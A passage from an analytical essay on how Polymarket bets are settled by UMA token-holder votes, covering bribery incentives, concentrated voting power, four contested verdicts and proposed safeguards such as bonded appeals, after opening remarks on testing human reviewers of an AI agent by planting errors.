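The planted errors would have to be rare, because people are more careful when errors are common. Adding five a day to the 1,009 alerts would raise the share of real errors from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, which reviewers would hardly notice. Each reviewer would see the agent's explanation on some days and only independent evidence on others, in random order. About 95 planted errors under each condition would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 40 per cent from one of 60 per cent, so the test would take less than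 six weeks.

The testers would need to record how many correct decisions reviewers blocked, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. They should also run a good automatic check on the same cases. If reviewers caught only 5 per cent of what the software missed, as in Anthropic's experiment, the money would be better spent improving the software, but if they caught half, there would be a strong case for keeping the reviewers.

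Planting errors to test reviewers works only where there is a right answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether 40 analyses written by AI agents contained major errors. Three reviewers assessed each analysis, and their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Disputes over whether a peace deal is permanent may be at least as hard to judge. Kleros could send each of these disputes to two separate juries and count how often they reach the same verdict. Agreement would not prove that the juries were right, but if they often disagreed, the outcome would depend largely on who served on the jury.

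## Can the reviewers be bought or captured?

A company can forbid its reviewers from betting on the cases they judge, and can dismiss or sue a reviewer who takes money for a verdict. UMA's voters, by contrast, are mostly anonymous, and anyone can become one by buying tokens. Because trading on Polymarket continues during a dispute, a voter can place a bet, argue for it in the chat room and then help decide whether it wins.

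Outsiders can also try to buy votes, sometimes very cheaply. Suppose a voter gains $1 by siding with the majority and loses $10 by opposing it. A briber promises $12 to everyone who votes for the wrong answer, but only if the right answer wins anyway.

| Voter's choice | If the right answer wins | If the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +$1 | −$10 |
| Wrong answer, no bribe | −$10 | +$1 |
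| Wrong answer, with the promise | +$2 | +$1 |

Suppose voters are rewarded for siding with the majority, and a briber promises a larger payment to anyone who votes for the wrong answer if that answer loses. Voting for the wrong answer then pays better whatever the other voters do. If enough of them accept, the wrong answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The voters have to believe the promise, but a smart contract could hold the money and pay it out automatically. Large token holders have a reason to refuse, since a corrupt verdict could make their tokens worth less.

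### What an attack has to cost

According to Kota, UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt the oracle would cost more than an attacker could gain. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, turn this aim into a condition that a system can check for each bet. In simplified form, a bet is safe if

A × S × D > G.

S is the value of the staked tokens, A is the share of them needed to control the vote, D is the fraction of that value the attacker would lose, and G is the gain from a wrong verdict.

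Liu and colleagues use open interest, the total value of the positions still open, as an upper limit on G. Open interest is usually much smaller than trading volume. If ten people in turn buy and resell the same share, volume rises each time, but only one share is left to pay out.

In UMA, the loss D that attackers risk when they win a vote is a fall in the value of their tokens, which could happen if other people stop trusting the oracle. The penalty for voting wrongly doesn't deter them, because UMA takes it from the minority and gives it to the majority. Attackers who win therefore pay no penalty and collect part of the honest voters' stake.

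*Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) put the token's price at 51 cents in May 2026 and the value of all tokens at about $46 million. If holders have staked half of the tokens, worth $23 million, controlling 65 per cent of the stake means holding about $15 million worth.

| Fall in the token's price after the attack | Attackers' loss |
|---|---|
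| 10% | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $7.5 million |
| 100% | $15 million |

Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing outcome trade near zero. If attackers bought 2 million of these shares at an average of 10 cents and then forced the wrong verdict, they would make $1.8 million. The attack would be profitable unless the token's price fell by more than 12 per cent.

An outsider would find it hard to acquire 65 per cent of the votes. Newly staked tokens increase the total, so an outsider would need about $43 million worth, but only $23 million worth would be unstaked. A more realistic danger is that existing holders would collude or sell their votes.

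The token's price peaked at $33.77 in February 2021 and had fallen to about 1/66 of that by May 2026. In *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026) point out that attacks get cheaper as the price falls. A lower price also leaves holders with less to lose.

### Who holds the votes

According to Rahman and colleagues, the top five wallets held 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes in late 2025, and the top 13 held over 65 per cent. Newer figures are similar. Outlook Money reported an analysis of votes over the three years to May 2026, which other outlets credit to Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal published its own analysis in May 2026, which Chepkova (2026) summarised in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* relied on Omer Aganihu for its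 figures on the June vote on the Iran peace bet, on which he had lost about $2,300.

| Votes examined | Wallets | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Top 5 | 45.6% |
| Late 2025 | Top 13 | Over 65% |
| Three years to May 2026 | 9 | About half |
| Most disputes in the Journal's analysis | Top 10 | Over half |
| Iran vote, June 2026 | Largest | 16.7% |
| Iran vote, June 2026 | Top 5 | 41.7% |
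| Iran vote, June 2026 | Top 7 | 50.3% |

If these shares apply to the whole stake, the 13 largest wallets had enough votes to pass any verdict in late 2025, and the top five had enough to block one, which takes only 35 per cent. But one person may control several wallets, which would make the concentration worse, and one wallet may be used to vote with tokens that belong to many people.

### Voters with money on the answer

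Devor randomly sampled 50 Polymarket bets that UMA's voters had decided over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the outcome, and all of these voters backed the side they had bet on. The Journal found a direct financial stake in only about one in five disputes, though it linked at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. The two studies covered different periods and may have used different tests for matching a voter to a bet.

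The perfect match between bets and votes doesn't show that the bets influenced the votes, because someone who honestly believes the answer is Yes will both bet on Yes and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the votes in question "were meaningless to the final resolution". Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether people should judge their own bets.

One voter, known as Scout, lost his place in the voting group UMA.rocks over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted to regularly voting on bets he held and defended the practice outright, telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about effort, because a voter without a bet has little reason to spend an hour reading about a ceasefire. But a trader who knows the right answer may have bet on a different one, and that is when the other voters most need him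 to vote honestly.

Polymarket replies that penalties for wrong votes deter people from voting dishonestly, whatever bets they hold. Whether they do depends on the sums involved. Suppose a voter has staked $2.3 million, a tenth of the total assumed above, and a wrong vote costs her 0.1 per cent of that stake, or $2,300. If she stands to win $55,000 on her bet, voting for her own side pays as long as it raises her chance of winning by more than about 4 percentage points, which a tenth of the votes could easily do.

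### Four contested verdicts

| Bet | Trading volume | Verdict | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine agrees to a US mineral deal before April 2025 | $7 million | Yes | Whether a deal existed |
| Ukraine's president wears a suit, decided July 2025 | Over $200 million | No | What counts as a suit |
| Strategy sells bitcoin by May 31, 2026 | $85 million | No | Whether a sale disclosed after the deadline counts |
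| US and Iran agree to a permanent peace by June 15, 2026 | $177 million | Yes | Whether the deal was permanent, and in time |

#### The Ukraine mineral deal

The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reported that the implied chance of Yes rose from 9 to 100 per cent between March 24 and 25, although Ukraine had not officially agreed to anything. Liu and colleagues say the voters accepted a premature proposal of Yes after someone challenged it.

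Suspicion fell on BornTooLate.eth, a "whale", or very large token holder. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reported that this account had built up more than 1.3 million tokens, but that the bet's largest winner gained only about $55,000. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents each, those tokens would be worth $663,000, so a fall of about 8 per cent would wipe out a gain of that size. The whale either expected the price to hold, had bets in other accounts, or wasn't voting for the money.

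Polymarket agreed that the verdict was wrong by its own standards. Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet* quotes a moderator who said the bet had gone against "our clarification", an official note on how to read the rules, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". Polymarket called the situation unprecedented and promised new monitoring. CoinDesk (2025) reported that it also defended UMA's voting process.

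This is the clearest error of the four, because a deal still under negotiation was not an agreement under any reasonable reading of the rules. It is weaker evidence of capture, because nobody has shown publicly that the people who decided the vote profited from it. Six weeks later UMA raised the threshold for a verdict from a simple majority to 65 per cent and began displaying Polymarket's clarifications in its voting app.

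#### Zelensky's suit

*Polymarket Embroiled in $160M Controversy Over Whether Zelensky Wore a Suit* quotes a user who wrote before the verdict that "we all know" the whales were rigging the vote. Lambur told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and argued that token holders would not wreck a system that gives their tokens value. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the user offered no proof and Lambur's argument assumes that the token's price would fall by enough to outweigh the gain from rigging a vote.

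People with nothing at stake also disagreed about the jacket, so someone could defensibly vote No without being bribed. It is more revealing that a trader in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* admitted to betting on how UMA would rule instead of on the facts.

UMA adds to this problem by advising voters to use the betting odds as a check, not as the basis for their vote, and to do extra research before voting against the odds. Voters and traders therefore watch each other. In March 2026, a voter with roughly 10 per cent of the votes announced that he would vote Yes on whether Donald Trump had spoken to Xi Jinping that month. Devor found that the implied chance of Yes then climbed as high as 96.5 per cent, without any fresh news of a conversation.

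#### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin, disclosed a bitcoin sale in a filing after the bet's deadline of May 31, 2026. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that some traders argued the company had sold before the deadline and the bet should pay Yes. The voters chose No.

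The disagreement was about whether a sale had to be disclosed by the deadline or only had to happen by then. A critic quoted by The Defiant said that "whales weaponize ambiguous rules" to save their positions, and recommended a rival platform where settlement would be deterministic. But a program would also have needed a rule on whether late disclosures counted.

#### The Iran peace deal

Polymarket offered bets on several dates by which the United States and Iran might agree to a permanent peace. Trading on them reached $478.91 million, according to Ynetnews.

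The rules, as reproduced in *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, accept any agreement that explicitly states that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", but not one that is "explicitly temporary". Both sides could cite the June 14 memorandum in their favour, because it declared a permanent end to the fighting but left a final agreement to be negotiated.

The deadline caused a separate dispute. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* says the rules for June 15 required an official signing or unequivocal confirmation by both governments. Trump had written that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed that the memorandum was final. Losing bettors replied that Trump signed it only on June 17. That day he told reporters that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

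The vote ended in Yes. A group of losing bettors threatened to sue, and Polymarket did not respond to the reporters' questions. Aganihu's analysis linked votes for Yes to at least three wallets that had bet on Yes. It also found that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3 per cent of the voting power and cast all of it for Yes.

The seven wallets cast half the votes, short of the 65 per cent needed, so Ynetnews overstated their power when it concluded that seven people had effectively decided the bet. The Block reported during the vote that more than 99 per cent of the voting power backed Yes. If that share held to the end, about 98 per cent of the votes outside the seven wallets also went to Yes, so the seven didn't override everyone else. Smaller voters may have followed them to avoid the penalty, though, and the vote count can't show whether they did.

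### Vague rules make capture cheaper

Critics tend to blame the whales for a disputed verdict, while UMA tends to blame the wording. The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose an attacker controls a share a of the votes, and a fraction h of the other votes would go to his side honestly. With a threshold of 65 per cent he wins if

a + (1 − a) × h ≥ 0.65, or equivalently a ≥ (0.65 − h) / (1 − h).

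| Honest votes that favour his side anyway | Share he must control | Value, if the stake is $23 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | $15.0 million |
| Half | 30% | $6.9 million |
| 60% | 12.5% | $2.9 million |

Someone trying to buy a verdict that the Dodgers won needs 65 per cent of the votes if everyone else knows they lost. If honest voters split evenly over a peace deal, the buyer needs less than half that share, and nobody can prove afterwards that the verdict was wrong. This suggests that clearer rules would do more to prevent capture than they might seem to, even though they would prevent only some disputes.

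He can also try to raise h by persuasion, which requires no tokens. One person told DL News that the trick was to build "momentum when it matters", just as UMA's voters were choosing, so that opponents posted their arguments too late. UMA warns that some people in the discussion may be trying to influence the vote for profit.

### Secret ballots, random juries and approved proposers

UMA's ballot is secret only until the reveal phase, so a briber can later check that the people he paid voted as agreed. Permanent secrecy would make this much harder, but it would also have prevented Devor from comparing votes with bets, and UMA would lose most of the evidence about conflicts of interest.

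UMA could instead ban people from voting on bets they hold. Honest voters would obey, but dishonest ones could bet from another wallet.

Random juries make it difficult to bribe people in advance, because nobody knows who will serve, but they also let a dishonest holder win by chance. A holder with 30 per cent of the stake can't win a vote of all token holders if everyone else is honest and agrees. If three jurors are drawn in proportion to stake, however, his wallets will get a majority of the seats about 22 per cent of the time. With seven jurors the chance is 13 per cent, and with 31 it is about 1 per cent. A system like Kleros therefore relies on someone paying for an appeal when the first draw gives a dishonest holder a majority.

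Polymarket's list of approved proposers limits who can propose an answer, which happens before any vote. It should reduce premature proposals like the one on Ukraine, and Liu and colleagues found that more than half of past challenges concerned proposals made before the specified time. However, anyone can still force a vote by disputing a correct answer twice, and the list does not limit who votes.

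The list also gives Risk Labs control over entry, since it updates the list each month and removes addresses that no longer qualify. A newcomer can build up a record only on questions that don't enforce the list, so if Polymarket enforced it on every question, nobody new could qualify. And if UMA's verdicts are the measure of a proposer's accuracy, the list rewards people for predicting how UMA's voters will vote, even when the voters are wrong.

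### A bonded appeal to a trusted second tier

Liu and colleagues keep the token vote but add a reviewer who can punish voters. Suppose a disputed bet has an open interest of $1.3 million.

1. The protocol treats $1.3 million as the most an attacker could gain. With a threshold of 65 per cent, it requires voters to put $2 million of stake behind the vote, because 65 per cent of $2 million is $1.3 million.
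2. It announces a reward, and voters decide how much stake to commit. If they commit less than $2 million, the bet has to wait.
3. The voters decide, and the bet pays out at once. The stake that supported the verdict stays locked during a review period.
4. Anyone who thinks the verdict is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted authority, the second tier.
5. If the authority agrees, the protocol takes the stake behind the wrong verdict and uses it to compensate the people who lost out.

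This raises D to 1 in the earlier formula. An attacker's loss no longer depends on how the token's price reacts, because he loses everything he used to win the vote. The authority doesn't reverse the payout, so honest winners don't have to wait for the review.

The same tokens can back several bets, but the protocol doesn't count them in full each time. A stake of $23 million could protect a total of about $15 million of possible gains at once. Polymarket's disputes would strain that limit. According to Outlook Money, UMA's voters settled 230 contracts in April 2026, or about 15 every two days. If one vote covered 15 contracts, the stake could protect an average open interest of about $1 million in each, and less while earlier stakes were still locked.

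The extra checking seems affordable. In a simulation on past Polymarket and UMA data, Liu and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the bets the protocol admitted needed a reward of at most about $20 if checking was cheap, $120 in the baseline and $500 if it was expensive. They would divide a fixed reward among voters in proportion to the stake each commits, which caps the cost but favours large holders. If each voter has to do $10 worth of checking, a $120 reward can cover the costs of at most 12 people, and someone with 1 per cent of the stake would get $1.20. The design protects a bet by putting enough money at risk, but that money may still come from the same few wallets.

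The protocol can't admit a bet that would need more stake than all the voters have, and Liu and colleagues suggest sending such bets straight to the second tier. With a total stake of $23 million, that would include any bet with more than about $15 million of open interest, so the largest and most tempting bets could bypass the voters.

The proof that attacks are unprofitable assumes that every bet has a correct answer that voters discover once they do the work, that someone appeals every manipulated verdict, and that the second tier always judges correctly. The Ukraine bet fits these assumptions reasonably well, but the Iran bet doesn't, because even an honest authority might have been unsure whether to punish the voters.

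### Who reviews the second tier?

If another group of token holders heard the appeals, someone could capture that group too. If the operator heard the appeals, users would again have to trust a company, as they do on Kalshi, but only for the appealed cases.

Polymarket already acts as a second tier when it chooses to. In 2024 UMA's voters decided that Barron Trump, Donald Trump's son, had not been involved in launching a cryptocurrency. Lambur told DL News that No was "the least bad answer" to an ambiguous question, but Polymarket publicly disagreed and paid refunds. It refused refunds in the Ukraine case, even though the verdict contradicted Polymarket's own clarification. On Trump and Xi, it announced before the verdict that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Devor found that dozens of voters then switched, and the bet settled as No, so the company's statement had more effect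 than a tenth of the votes had.

That influence can correct mistakes, and may well have done so here. But it follows no fixed procedure, and the company has its own commercial interests. Traders can't know in advance whether the company will clarify a rule, pay a refund or do nothing.

The cost-of-corruption condition also applies to a second tier, even one that stakes no tokens. Suppose three named arbitrators each expect to earn another $1.5 million from this work. An attacker has to bribe two of them, who together would lose $3 million if caught. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, their expected loss is only $1.5 million, so they can safely judge a bet worth $1 million but not one worth $10 million. Publishing their reasons, barring them from betting and letting outsiders audit a sample of their decisions would raise the chance of catching them. The chain of review eventually ends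 with someone whom users can sue, dismiss or abandon, and designers should say who that is.

A corrupt second tier could take the stakes of voters who had been right, which would be a new danger. Separating its power to punish from the payout limits the damage, but honest voters would still need some protection, such as a second opinion before they lose large sums.

### What evidence would show capture?

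Capture is possible when a few voters hold much of the voting power, and voters who have bet on the outcome they vote for have a motive. Showing that capture happened requires evidence that the verdict would otherwise have been different.

The simplest check is to remove every vote from a wallet with a bet on the outcome and count again. Anyone with the data could test Lambur's claim that such votes were meaningless, which implies that no verdict would change. The timing of trades would also help, since it would be suspicious if a voter bought shares in the losing outcome after a dispute began, voted for that outcome, and then sold both the shares and the tokens.

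Researchers could also follow the same voters across many disputes. If Scout interpreted rules strictly when he had no bet but loosely whenever that paid him, his honest opinions would not explain the pattern.

Researchers could separate capture from vague wording by giving independent readers the rules and the evidence available at the time, without the odds or the verdict. If the readers split, the question was ambiguous. If nearly all rejected the verdict, the voters made a mistake or had another motive. Suppose readers rejected 10 per cent of verdicts when no voter had a bet and 20 per cent when at least one did. About 200 disputes of each kind would usually be enough to detect that difference, and *Strange Judges* reports that the Journal found more than 300 with an interested voter. The researchers would have to compare bets of similar size and subject, because large, ambiguous bets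 probably attract both more interested voters and more disagreement.

Finding no difference would be less informative, since a careful voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to her.
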